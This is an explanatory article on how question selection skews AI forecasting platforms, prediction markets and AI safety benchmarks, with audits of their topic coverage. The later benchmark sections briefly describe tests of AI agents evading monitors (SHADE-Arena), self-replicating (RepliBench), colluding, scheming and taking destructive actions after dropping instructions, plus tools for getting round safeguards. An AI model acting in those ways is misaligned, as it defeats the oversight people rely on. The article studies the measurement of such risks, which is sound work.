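# Question selection bias in AI forecasting and AI safety benchmarks

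## What question selection bias is and where it enters

Question selection bias is a systematic gap between the questions that people ask or test and the questions that bear most on the outcomes they care about. It affects both AI forecasts and AI safety benchmarks, because they can cover only what someone has turned into a question with a checkable answer. Accurate forecasts and well-run benchmarks can still mislead readers about AI risk if they leave out the important questions.

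### From a concern to a question and a test

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorized limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. Nobody can forecast or test this as it stands, because it leaves open how large a departure counts and who would certify that the operator had run out of options. Someone has to operationalize the concern, which means turning it into a question or test with a definite answer.

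In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about human extinction caused by AI, and turned the warning signs the interviewees named into 75 questions. One question is whether, by 2050, AI developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI system, at a cost above $5 million, after it shows power-seeking behavior such as acquiring significant resources or manipulating people.

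The question is carefully written, but it still leaves out many cases of loss of control. It doesn't count a system that its developers never catch, one that they catch but keep running because it makes money, or one that they shut down at a cost of $1 million. It does count a successful shutdown, so it can resolve "yes" even if people kept control throughout. None of this is an error, because McCaslin and colleagues wanted a warning sign rather than a definition. But drawing a conclusion about loss of control from the answer requires a further judgment about how the two are connected.

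The study's 75 other questions help to predict the answer to its ultimate question, which is whether the human population will fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. The ultimate question also has a gap, because the answer would be "no" if AI systems ran everything and billions of people lived on without any say.

Questions like these go to a forecasting platform or a prediction market. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, publishes questions with written rules for settling them, collects probabilities from its users and combines these into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Once a question is settled, the platform scores everyone who took part. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if the event happens. If a share that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, traders are putting the chance at about 30%. This is a rough estimate,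 and *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, warns that thin trading, strategic bets and risk premiums can all push a price away from the true probability.

A safety benchmark tests AI systems directly. Its makers write a fixed set of test cases, run a model through them, grade each response by a rule and report a total. For example, they might give a model 200 tasks in a closed test environment, order it to stop halfway through each, and report how often it stops. The score would cover one model, over minutes, with an operator who is watching and willing to give the order. It would not cover the months in which a firm comes to depend on a system, or an operator who never gives the order because the firm would lose too much by stopping.

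Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that a model can do well on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, without having good vision in general.

### The filters a question must pass

Every forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it, and those rules need a public source. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend numerical data that a reliable body publishes regularly. The platform rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. The guidelines also set a "Clairvoyance Test", which they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the future could say definitively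 whether the event happened. One example they give of a question that does poorly on this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply, which is the main concern of many people who worry about AI.

The same filter removes most of what happens inside AI companies. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* discourages questions that depend on a person or group using particular words, because people under pressure choose vague ones. This discourages asking whether a laboratory will admit to an incident. Automated pipelines apply a similar filter. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), a study of AI forecasting, screens questions with a language model instructed to discard "unverifiable private matters".

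The answer also has to arrive soon enough. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, lists questions that resolve only when it is already too late, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity. The rules for resolving a question may also stop working before a distant date. For example, *Types of specification problems in forecasting* observes that a question may rely on a news outlet that later closes. Metaculus welcomes questions that run ten years or more, but nobody learns for years who was right, so forecasters lack the feedback they need to improve. Resolved questions therefore cover almost nothing about 2050 or 2100, or about slow changes such as growing human dependence on AI.

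People who want to rank forecasters also need questions on which forecasters differ. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, ask for large numbers of "diverse and difficult questions", and a question that everybody puts near zero doesn't help rank forecasters. McCaslin and colleagues asked their interviewees for warning signs with at least a 10% chance of occurring. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, illustrate the reasoning with nuclear war. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would be very informative but is extremely unlikely, while deadly naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far likelier but not very informative. They advise question writers to aim somewhere between. This advice is sensible, but it excludes a sudden AI catastrophe with no likely precursor.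 Some very unlikely outcomes still become questions, such as Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, which drew 211 forecasters and a community prediction of 1%.

Metaculus next filters questions by interest, approving only about as many as its forecasters can attend to. Users vote on drafts, and moderators by default reject those with a clearly negative balance. This puts narrow technical questions about alignment at a disadvantage, because few users can judge them. One draft, Metaculus' *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system*, is about how many deaths such a system will cause before 2050, and it carries a notice that moderators must approve it before anyone can forecast. The notice shows that drafts need approval, but not how the moderators judged this one. The platform's content rules also discourage questions that could reward harmful acts or spread dangerous information,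 and a precise question about how AI might help someone build a bioweapon could do both.

Good questions also take a lot of work to write. McCaslin and colleagues name labor as a primary limitation of their method, which took more than 20 interviews. Even a phrase like "leading lab" is hard to define. *Hurdles* defines it as a lab that has, within the last two years, done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time, but raises the concern that nobody would keep the records needed to check this. Tournaments add to the workload because organizers need 30 or more questions to identify the best forecasters statistically, according to *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*. Writers therefore favor questions they can copy from a recurring table over ones that take days to define or research.

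Writing questions now takes less work. Bosse and colleagues built a system that writes and resolves questions automatically, without the reliance on weather and stock data that limited earlier attempts. But automation does not create a public source where none exists. Generators that work from news articles also add a further skew because, as Paleka and colleagues note, the news seldom covers what failed to happen.

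### Scoring rare events and extinction

The last filter is the score, which should reward honest answers. Most forecasting studies use the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on the forecast. The second is the penalty for error and is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

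Understating the chance of a rare event worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score very little. Suppose the true chance of some AI catastrophe is 1%. A forecaster who says 1% has an expected score of 0.0099 (lower is better). One who says 0.1%, understating the risk tenfold, has an expected score of 0.009981, which is only 0.000081 worse. Saying 40% on a fair coin adds 0.01 to the expected score, more than 120 times as much, though few people would call it the worse mistake. On any single question, the forecaster who says 0.1% has a 99% chance of getting the better score, because that forecast scores better whenever the catastrophe doesn't happen. It would take about 2,000 independent questions of this kind for the expected difference in total score to reach twice its standard deviation, and there aren't that many independent AI catastrophes to ask about.

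In a mixed set, questions about common events outweigh questions about rare ones in the average Brier score, where lower is better. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the coin flips averages 0.125. Another forecaster, with no skill on the rare events but modestly better than chance on the coin flips, averages about 0.1. A benchmark that ranks forecasters by average Brier score would therefore favor the second.

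Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for existential risks. It depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so anyone who says 0% to something that then occurs receives an infinite penalty. Under this rule, the penalty is about 0.014 for the tenfold understatement and about 0.020 for the coin mistake, a much more sensible ratio. But the rule adds no evidence, and by the same arithmetic, separating the two forecasters would still take roughly 1,100 questions.

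Scoring gives forecasters no incentive to report their true probability of human extinction, because nobody could collect a reward afterwards. If anyone is left to receive a score, the answer was "no" and the Brier penalty for a forecast of q is q², so a forecast of zero minimizes the penalty whatever the forecaster believes. *Hurdles* argues that anyone betting on whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth should also say "no", because the winnings are worth less if the answer is "yes". A high forecast may also prompt people to act in ways that make it wrong. Asking for the probability if nobody acts avoids this problem, but the question then cannot resolve once somebody does.

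People do not always follow such incentives. On average, the experts in McCaslin and colleagues' study put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 17%. Readers will never be able to use a score to decide whether to trust that 17% over someone else's 1%.

### What people ask, what has resolved and what gets attention

The filters above shape which questions people ask. Two other biases often get mixed up with this one, and they need different repairs.

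One form of question selection bias arises when a data set includes only questions that have already resolved. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve "yes" tomorrow but cannot resolve "no" until 2040, so any early collection of resolved questions contains too many events that happened. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) examined 2,018 Metaculus events with outcomes available in August 2024 and found 35 whose scheduled resolution dates were still in the future. These were in the data only because they had happened early. Paleka and colleagues found the same fault in at least 3.8% of one forecasting data set and at least 10% of another. In AI forecasting, milestones that arrive early enter the record while pending ones stay out, so progress looks faster than the full list of questions would suggest.

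This bias can be corrected by dropping the questions that resolved early, as *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) did with 35 of its questions. *CruxBench* handles the related problem of questions that never resolve by keeping them and counting their information as zero, so that its averages don't rest only on questions that are easy to resolve. This is a fair way to calculate the averages, but it gives an important question that nobody can settle the same value as a pointless one.

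Bias can also enter when questions are sampled by popularity. Paleka and colleagues report that Polymarket, a prediction market, leans heavily towards cryptocurrency prices and sport, while its rival Manifold hosts many personal questions, such as whether the question's author will go to the gym. The Effective Altruism Forum post *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* complains that the enormous trading volumes produce odds on basketball players and on bitcoin's price over the next five minutes. Anyone who samples by popularity will miss an excellent AI question that hardly anyone visits. McCaslin and colleagues offer a reason to expect this, which is that popular questions often matter more in themselves than as signs of something else.

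### The streetlight, and rigor against relevance

An old joke describes the general problem. A drunk man who lost his keys in the park looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Versions of the joke date back at least to the 1920s, and in 1964 Abraham Kaplan gave social scientists the phrase "the principle of the drunkard's search".

Forecasters have a good reason to choose precise questions, because they can't score accuracy on vague ones. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that a pundit who says something "might happen" could mean 10% or 90%, and if it doesn't happen can always reply that it nearly did, or soon will. Tournaments prevent this. In the one that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013, five research programs competed on Brier scores over more than 200 questions, on subjects from oil prices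 to leadership changes in Zimbabwe. Each year, the winning team selected its top 2% of forecasters as "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record on short-range questions, and they kept their advantage from one year to the next.

Critics called the early tournaments games of trivial pursuits, and Karger and colleagues, including Tetlock, see a real trade-off between rigor and relevance behind the objection. Questions that resolve quickly and cleanly may have little to do with a policymaker's problem, while questions that plainly matter may take decades to settle. *Hurdles* gives a good example of a clean but less relevant question from AI, noting that the first question in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress was how many papers on language processing researchers would post online by 2030.

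Karger and colleagues propose asking both kinds of question so that the strengths of one offset the weaknesses of the other. They admit that someone must still choose the early warning signs, and that there is no objective way to check whether those choices are good. To address this, they suggest having skilled forecasters rate the questions before any questions resolve.

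## Checking which AI questions forecasting platforms ask

To check whether a forecasting platform neglects important AI questions, an auditor lists all the questions within a stated scope, sorts them by topic, and calculates each topic's share of the questions and of the attention they attract. The auditor then compares these shares with those in a set of questions that experts consider important. Each step involves choices that can change the result.

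### Choosing what to count

Polymarket groups related markets into what it calls events. An election, for example, is one event with a separate market for each candidate. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers trading on the platform from November 2022 to March 2026, in 614,883 markets across 255,427 events. Sport had 52% of the markets but only 25% of the events, while cryptocurrency had 34% of the markets and 67% of the events, so the largest topic on Polymarket depends on whether one counts markets or events.

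The same problem arises with AI. Polymarket ran an event on which company would have the best AI model at the end of January 2026. PolymarketScan's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* lists 11 markets, one for each named company. Accrue's page of the same title lists 25, because it also includes "any other company" and 13 placeholders such as "Company L", none of which had any trading. An auditor could count this event as 1, 11 or 25 AI questions.

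The mix of questions also depends on whether an auditor counts every market that ran during a period or only those open on one day. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, collected 102,275 events from ten prediction markets up to August 2025, excluding sport, and found that the median market lasts just over a day. If a platform runs a new market every day on a company's share price and a single year-long market on AI regulation, the ratio of share-price markets to regulation markets is 365 to 1 over the year but 1 to 1 on any given day. Gebele and Matthes also found that about 6% of events had an equivalent or closely related event on another platform, so an auditor who combines platforms should remove duplicates.

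Topic labels can differ just as much. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe count 4,308 Polymarket markets under "Tech", while *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 20,330 under "Science". Neither label isolates AI, so an auditor has to read the questions or have a language model classify them, and should publish the category definitions so that others can check the results. Gebele and Matthes' classifier instructions include a separate category for AI and computing, which an auditor could reuse.

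An auditor can measure attention by counting people, forecasts or money. McCaslin and colleagues prefer the number of different people, because a few users who update often can inflate the number of forecasts or trades. Excluding questions with little activity before counting would hide neglected topics. Paleka and colleagues found that more than half of the Manifold questions that resolved in each month of the second half of 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters. Some of these questions were trivial, but many were reasonable.

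### The Forecasting Research Institute's topic audit

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published an audit of the topics covered by AI forecasting questions. The institute collected 265 questions from forecasting platforms, 253 of them from Metaculus and Manifold, and compared them with the 75 questions from its expert interviews.

Three raters each invented five to ten categories for the expert-derived questions and assigned every question to at least one. The team then merged the categories into four topics using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings tend to vary together. FRI's "acceleration" topic covers AI capabilities and investment. The alignment topic covers whether AI systems do what people intend and whether safety research is working.

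FRI's headline figures are shares of all the labels, of which there are 396 for the platform questions and 123 for the expert set. The table also gives the share of questions with each label, calculated from FRI's counts. These columns add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels.

| Topic | Share of platform labels | Share of expert-set labels | Share of platform questions | Share of expert-set questions |
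|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and investment | 48% | 36% | 72% | 59% |
| Social, political and economic | 33% | 24% | 49% | 39% |
| Alignment | 12% | 20% | 18% | 33% |
| Harms from AI | 7% | 20% | 10% | 33% |

Capabilities were the largest topic in both sets, so the experts also thought them worth asking about. The sets differed mainly in how much they covered other topics. The platforms had about seven questions on capabilities for each question on harms, while the expert set had fewer than two.

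Popular questions leaned further toward capabilities. FRI labeled nine platform questions with large numbers of participants, after excluding any directly about AI causing extinction. It put six under capabilities, two under social, political and economic topics, one under alignment and none under harms. The subjects included AI-made movies, chess-playing language models and RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. Nine questions are too few for reliable shares, and FRI limited how many came from well-known question writers, whose followings attract forecasters.

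Questions on the same topic can still differ in content. One member of the team took 31 alignment indicators that interviewees had named and looked for the closest platform question to each. Existing questions wholly or mostly captured only two indicators, partly captured 12, mostly missed 12 and entirely missed five. One interviewee had named an AI accident that kills more than 100 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and a platform already had almost exactly that question. Another had named a new generation of machine learning researchers with a culture friendly to alignment work, but the closest platform question was whether experts in 2050 would think that the 2020s' concern about AI risk had been justified. Only two of the platforms' 47 alignment questions dealt with AI systems that deceive people or seek power.

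Two of FRI's selection rules may have biased the sample in opposite directions, but the audit did not measure either effect. FRI included only questions that would resolve in 2027 or later, which removed many of the short-range questions that platforms host. Short-range questions are often about release dates and benchmark scores, so the full platforms may have leaned even further toward capabilities than the sample did. FRI also required Manifold questions to have at least 50 traders, to avoid duplicates and poor questions. This could have removed technical alignment questions that few people wanted to trade, which would make the sample lean further toward capabilities than Manifold as a whole.

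The expert set is also a narrow standard. FRI found its interviewees through its funders and its own contacts, and 13 of the 21 experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 above 10%. The interviewers asked them what events would change that estimate. People answering that question will naturally talk about alignment and harms, whereas labor economists asked about wages would have produced a different set. The audit is good evidence that the platforms gave less space to the concerns of people worried about extinction, but not that they neglected what AI experts in general consider important. Its shares also describe the platforms as they were a few years ago.

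### What prediction markets ask about AI

Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company, examined Polymarket and its US rival Kalshi in the magazine Asterisk (2026). He began with about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to early March 2026. He removed categories he considered never useful, such as sport, cryptocurrency prices and entertainment, which left 13,500. His company's software then sorted these by five possible uses: monitoring risks, interpreting news, anticipating policy, checking leaders' claims and producing new information. He judged 6,797 markets potentially useful, or about 3.5% of the original total.

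Only "some dozens" of the markets track AI, with $25 million in trading. That is less than 0.4% of the roughly $6.6 billion in the markets that Schwarz assigned to the other four uses. He also thinks the AI markets are not good enough to help anyone choose a model, a supplier or a regulation, but he expects people would want better ones.

Schwarz's figure of 6,797 depends heavily on his own view of what is useful. He excluded election markets because polls already give good odds, and company earnings because he finds those markets formulaic. He also removed Kalshi's whole climate and weather category, although he calls climate questions arguably as important as tracking conflicts. Removing stocks and earnings could have removed some AI markets too, such as those about chipmakers' results. He also has a commercial interest in his conclusion that AI forecasters will probably replace prediction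 markets for most readers. But a great many AI markets would have to be misplaced to turn a few dozen into a substantial share.

Trading on useful questions has not grown along with trading overall. By Schwarz's count, monthly trading in useful markets fell from a peak of $534 million around the 2024 US election to about $466 million by early 2026, while betting on sport and cryptocurrency grew hugely.

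Other recent counts also suggest a small share for AI. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, Polymarket's "Tech" category has 0.4% of the events, 0.7% of the markets and 1.1% of the money, or about $260 million. AI is only part of this category, though some AI markets may be under finance or politics instead. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses a language model to classify 4,229 Metaculus questions and 7,126 Polymarket questions that had resolved by January 2026. It puts 7% of the Metaculus questions and 3% of the Polymarket questions under science and technology, compared with 40% and 63% under politics and government. But only 226 of these Polymarket questions are about sport, so the collection is far from representative of the platform. None of these counts separates AI from other technology, so they cannot update FRI's comparison of topics within AI.

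### "Best AI model" markets and the Arena leaderboard

Most of the AI markets Schwarz describes are about which laboratory will have the top model on a given date. Many resolve based on the Arena leaderboard, formerly called Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the Arena website enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site uses these votes to score each model.

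Under the rules for the January 2026 event, which Accrue reproduces, the company whose model had the highest score in the text table at noon Eastern time on January 31 would win. If two models tied, the winner would be the company whose name came first in the alphabet. The rules also specified the table with "style control" switched off. Style control is an adjustment for features such as the length and formatting of answers, so switching it off lets a model gain votes from presentation. The market on the best company at the end of 2026 relies on the same leaderboard, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*

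This question easily passes the filters described in the previous section because the score is public and the organizers can reuse the same rules every month.

The answer is much less useful to someone buying an AI system. A hospital choosing software to summarize patient records needs to know how often it invents a diagnosis, what it costs and whether it protects private data. Visitors' votes on general requests don't measure any of these. The market also depends only on who is first, so a tie broken alphabetically counts the same as a large lead. The leader at noon on a Saturday may lose first place the following week, long before the hospital signs a contract.

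A regulator needs different information, such as whether a model can help someone attack a power grid or whether its safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them. The vote count could stay the same as a model became more dangerous, or rise only because its writing became more pleasant. The leaderboard also omits models that companies use internally and never submit.

Schwarz similarly objects that Arena relies on votes instead of objective task scores, and adds that Kalshi's weekly version covers too short a period to inform any decision. The votes do contain some information, since a company building a chatbot for the public has good reason to care which answers people like. But the price is not a forecast of which AI system is most capable, most useful or most dangerous.

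### Measuring attention in dollars

Schwarz's figure of $25 million for all AI markets is hard to reconcile with the trackers' figures. Accrue gives $29.0 million for the January 2026 event alone, and its *Which company has the best AI model end of February?* gives $22.5 million for the February event.

One possible explanation is that people measure trading volume in different ways. Paradigm's *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted* (2025) distinguishes cash-flow volume, the dollars that change hands, from notional volume, the number of shares traded. Because a winning share pays $1, trackers can report the number of shares as if it were dollars. Someone who buys a million shares at a tenth of a cent pays $1,000 but adds $1 million to notional volume. Paradigm, which invests in Kalshi, also found that many trackers had counted each Polymarket trade twice, though that error would only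 double the total.

The choice of volume measure can matter a lot for markets on individual companies. PolymarketScan attributes $7.5 million of trading to the market on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, and $7.3 million to the one on Mistral, a French AI company. Together, these are just over half of the event's total, although traders gave each company a 0.1% chance. Polymarket Explorer's *Will Meituan have the best AI model at the end of January* lists $258,000 for the Meituan market, so PolymarketScan's figure is about 29 times as large. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the two trackers nearly agree, at $1.2 million and $1 million. The difference between notional and cash-flow volume could explain this pattern if people mostly bought very cheap shares in Meituan, but neither tracker defines its figure.

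Which market looks more popular depends on whether popularity is measured by volume or by number of traders. On PolymarketScan, the Meituan market has more than six times the volume of the xAI market, *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of January*. But Polymarket Explorer records 2,909 traders in the xAI market, more than five times the 551 in the Meituan market.

An auditor should therefore take the volume from the platform's own page and check what it measures. Protos' *Polymarket volume misreported as data providers double-count trades, report* cites a Polymarket-affiliated analyst who says that Polymarket's website, like Kalshi's, shows notional volume and counts each trade once. Even a correct notional figure can overstate interest in outcomes that almost nobody expects, so an audit should also report the number of traders.

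### Important questions that markets lack

An auditor can also start from the important questions and look for markets that answer them. In January 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a long-standing supporter of prediction markets, tried this in *Mantic Monday*. He listed the questions about the future on which important disagreements turn. Several concern AI:

- whether the AI bubble will pop
- whether scaling, meaning training ever larger models on more data and computing power, will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI)
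- whether AI will be misaligned
- whether selling US chips to China will help it win the AI race

His list also includes whether Donald Trump will turn the United States into a dictatorship, whether looser building rules will lower rents and by how much, and whether the capture of Venezuela's president will weaken international law.

Alexander admits that some of these questions won't be answered for a long time, some are conditional and some are hard to resolve. The question about misalignment has no obvious resolution date or public source for the answer. The bubble question could be resolved using a fall in share prices, but someone would have to decide how large a fall counts.

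Answering the chips question requires comparing a world with the sales to one without them. Markets can price an outcome under each condition, but the difference in price may not reflect the policy's effect. In Alexander's example, one political party's policies always add three percentage points more to economic growth than the other's. An oil discovery would also raise growth, and would make voters more likely to elect the party with the worse policies. Traders who allow for this produce conditional prices that differ by only 1.4 points instead of three. The chips question has the same weakness, because a government may be more willing to sell chips when it believes China is far behind.

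He thinks these problems may be solvable, but the platforms have little reason to look for solutions while sports betting is so profitable. By his figures, sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Regulation explains part of the difference, because US regulators tolerated bets on sport but disliked bets on war, and Polymarket had operated offshore.

The list is one writer's choice, and he did not search every platform for each item. Metaculus has a question on whether the control problem will be solved, which is close to his question about misalignment. His approach is still useful because it can reveal a missing question, which a table of topic shares cannot. An auditor who repeats it should write the list before looking at the platform, then record the closest existing question for each item and what that question leaves out.

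### Looking only at questions that have resolved

Many audits use resolved questions because only these have outcomes to compare with the forecasts. As the previous section explained, this favors events that happened early. For example, an early set of Metaculus questions contained 41 on the date of some AI development, of which seven had resolved. Six of the seven developments had come earlier than forecasters expected, and five of those had come before the date by which forecasters gave them only a 25% chance of happening. Looking at these seven alone would give the misleading impression that AI was advancing much faster than predicted.

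Including the other 34 questions changes this picture, because the full set gives no sign that AI was outrunning the forecasts and weakly suggests the opposite. According to the community's forecasts, 11 of the 41 developments had at least a 25% chance of having happened by the time of the count. Adding up the lowest chances consistent with those forecasts gives an expected total of nearly six, but four had happened. The remaining 30 each had a chance below 25%, and three had happened, which could be more or fewer than expected depending on the exact forecasts. The numbers are small, and the set is too old to be evidence about current forecasts of AI.

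A separate group of 41 questions avoided much of this bias by asking whether a development would occur by a fixed date less than a year away. The median forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. A total that low would have had about a 2.5% chance if the questions were independent. But faster progress in AI would make many of the developments more likely at once, so this evidence is weaker than it would be if they were independent.

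AI questions may be especially prone to this bias. *Time preference effects in forecasting* separates Metaculus questions about events with a fixed date, such as elections, from questions about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Politics dominates the fixed-date questions. Technology is more common among the others, which can resolve "yes" early, so an audit of resolved questions may distort the record on technology more than on elections.

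Overdue questions that remain unresolved leave another gap. One person who wrote AI questions for Metaculus planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones, but had not done so 18 months later. An auditor should list every question due by a chosen date and report how many are still unresolved.

### The platforms' defense

Forecasting platforms mainly aim to produce accurate forecasts and usually let people choose what to forecast, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. When FRI had forecasters rate how informative questions were about extinction, the platforms' popular questions scored lower than a set FRI had designed for this purpose. This is unsurprising, since the platforms weren't trying to maximize information about AI risk.

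Many popular questions also matter in themselves, whether or not their answers help predict extinction. On July 25, 2024, the top five questions on Metaculus included who would win the US presidential election and whether an AI company would be a military power five years after AGI. McCaslin and colleagues thought that only one of the five, on when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was interesting mainly as a sign of something else.

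Better questions may also attract little interest. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, as experts had long recommended. According to Schwarz, they averaged only $8,000 in trading. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one market gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December, which they did. Schwarz found no hospital system or health agency that had adopted the forecasts.

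This is a fair defense of a platform that offers popular questions to people who enjoy forecasting. It does less to explain the gap in FRI's audit, because harm from AI also matters in itself. A question about an AI accident that kills 100 people would be worth asking even if we learned nothing about extinction from the answer. Yet only one in ten platform questions dealt with harms.

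## Checking which risks safety benchmarks test

An auditor of safety benchmarks lists the risks that matter, matches each test to the risks it covers, and puts the number of tests for each risk in a table. The table shows which risks the benchmarks barely test or leave out. As with forecasting questions, the result depends on which tests the auditor includes and who wrote the list of risks.

### Mapping test questions to the EU code of practice

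The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice sets out how to meet them. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) uses 13 capabilities and nine behavioral tendencies from the code as its list of risks. The researchers chose six benchmarks after checking which ones five large developers mention in their public documents. Of the 194,955 questions in these benchmarks, 59% came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 30% from BBQ, a test of social bias.

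Researchers labeled 597 of the questions by hand and used those labels to compare three language models as classifiers. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labeled the whole collection. Its agreement with the researchers was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Five of the 22 categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination between them. There were five questions on autonomy, 15 on power-seeking, and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. More than 100,000 questions were on hallucination, which means presenting false information as fact.

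The question counts overstate how well some of the other categories are covered. Prandi and colleagues assign 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, to loss of control. But 813 of these are about misalignment, and most of those test knowledge of the ethical theories that appear in philosophy exams. Only 31 are about anything other than misalignment. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the questions in each category before treating it as covered.

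The classifier also made at least one doubtful choice. It labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 difficult academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully, and Prandi and colleagues conclude that this risk is a high priority in the exam. But the classifier also labeled exactly 1,852 of the questions as testing hallucination, which suggests that it gave one large batch both labels. The researchers had checked only 30 of the exam's questions by hand.

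The zeros are easier to believe, because a collection of exam questions is unlikely to include a test of self-replication. For the same reason, they are weak evidence about whether such tests exist elsewhere. Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that developers commonly disclose, and acknowledge that companies also use specialized, often confidential tests. They left out SecureBio, a specialized test, even though their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic use it. The study is good evidence that a developer can't show its model is under control by citing these six benchmarks, but not that developers never test for loss of control.

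### Gaps that newer tests have filled

Tests of AI agents fill several of these gaps. An agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions, such as running code or sending email. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) identifies 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 and sorts them into ten categories of risk. It separates the risks each benchmark was designed to test from those the benchmark only touches on. Six benchmarks are mainly about autonomy and control, and nine are about groups of agents.

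| Category with no questions in the EU mapping | Examples of tests that address it |
|---|---|
| Evading human oversight | SHADE-Arena gives agents a hidden harmful task to complete while appearing harmless to a monitor |
| Self-replication | RepliBench has 86 tasks, including copying a model's weights and obtaining computing power |
| Automated AI research | MLE-bench tests machine learning engineering, which is part of AI research |
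| Collusion between AI systems | ColludeBench looks for secret coordination in settings such as pricing and auctions |
| Conflict or poor coordination | Little: no benchmark in Li and colleagues' set tests how one agent's error spreads to others |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built RepliBench, and researchers at Anthropic helped build SHADE-Arena. Both benchmarks date from 2025, the same year as the EU mapping, so some of the gaps in the mapping came from its choice of benchmarks.

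A benchmark can test for a risk without covering it thoroughly. All six autonomy and control benchmarks run in sandboxes, which are isolated test environments. Five of them don't measure whether the agent does any useful work, so an agent that refuses every task would pass. Results can also depend on small details of the setup. In one of the six, removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%.

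Several benchmarks can address a risk and still leave part of it untested. Seven address memory, for example, and six of these are devoted to it, but all six test attacks in which an outsider plants false or malicious information. None tests what happens when an agent on a long task summarizes its own history to save space and drops an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues report that this has already led agents to take destructive actions in real use.

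Robustness is the only one of the ten categories that no benchmark was mainly designed to test, though seven touch on it. It includes whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a situation, and whether an early mistake grows over a long task.

Other reviewers might fill in the table differently. One author assigned the categories, and three language models then checked them for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries, but Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates the table's reliability, because the models had seen the existing answers.

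### Known and unforeseen risks

A table of topics doesn't show whether a test could reveal a problem its makers had not thought of. To examine this, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* using the Rumsfeld matrix, named after the former US defense secretary who spoke of "known unknowns". The matrix sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them.

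| What the benchmark tests | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks, with preset triggers | 170 | ToxiGen uses established prompts to test for toxic text |
| New forms of understood risks | 33 | GPTFuzz automatically alters prompts to find new ways around safeguards |
| Documented risks that safety testing neglects | 5 | CARNOVEL tests self-driving systems in unfamiliar conditions |
| Unforeseen risks | 2 | LLMArena has several AI agents interact |

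Yu and colleagues searched conference papers and preprints for the word "benchmark" together with terms such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They read the papers in batches, stopped finding new patterns after about 160 papers, and continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark and another reviewed the result. This method is a good way to find the different kinds of benchmark, but it doesn't produce a random sample, and Yu and colleagues describe their exact counts as indicative. The search would also miss evaluations that a company describes only in its report on a new model.

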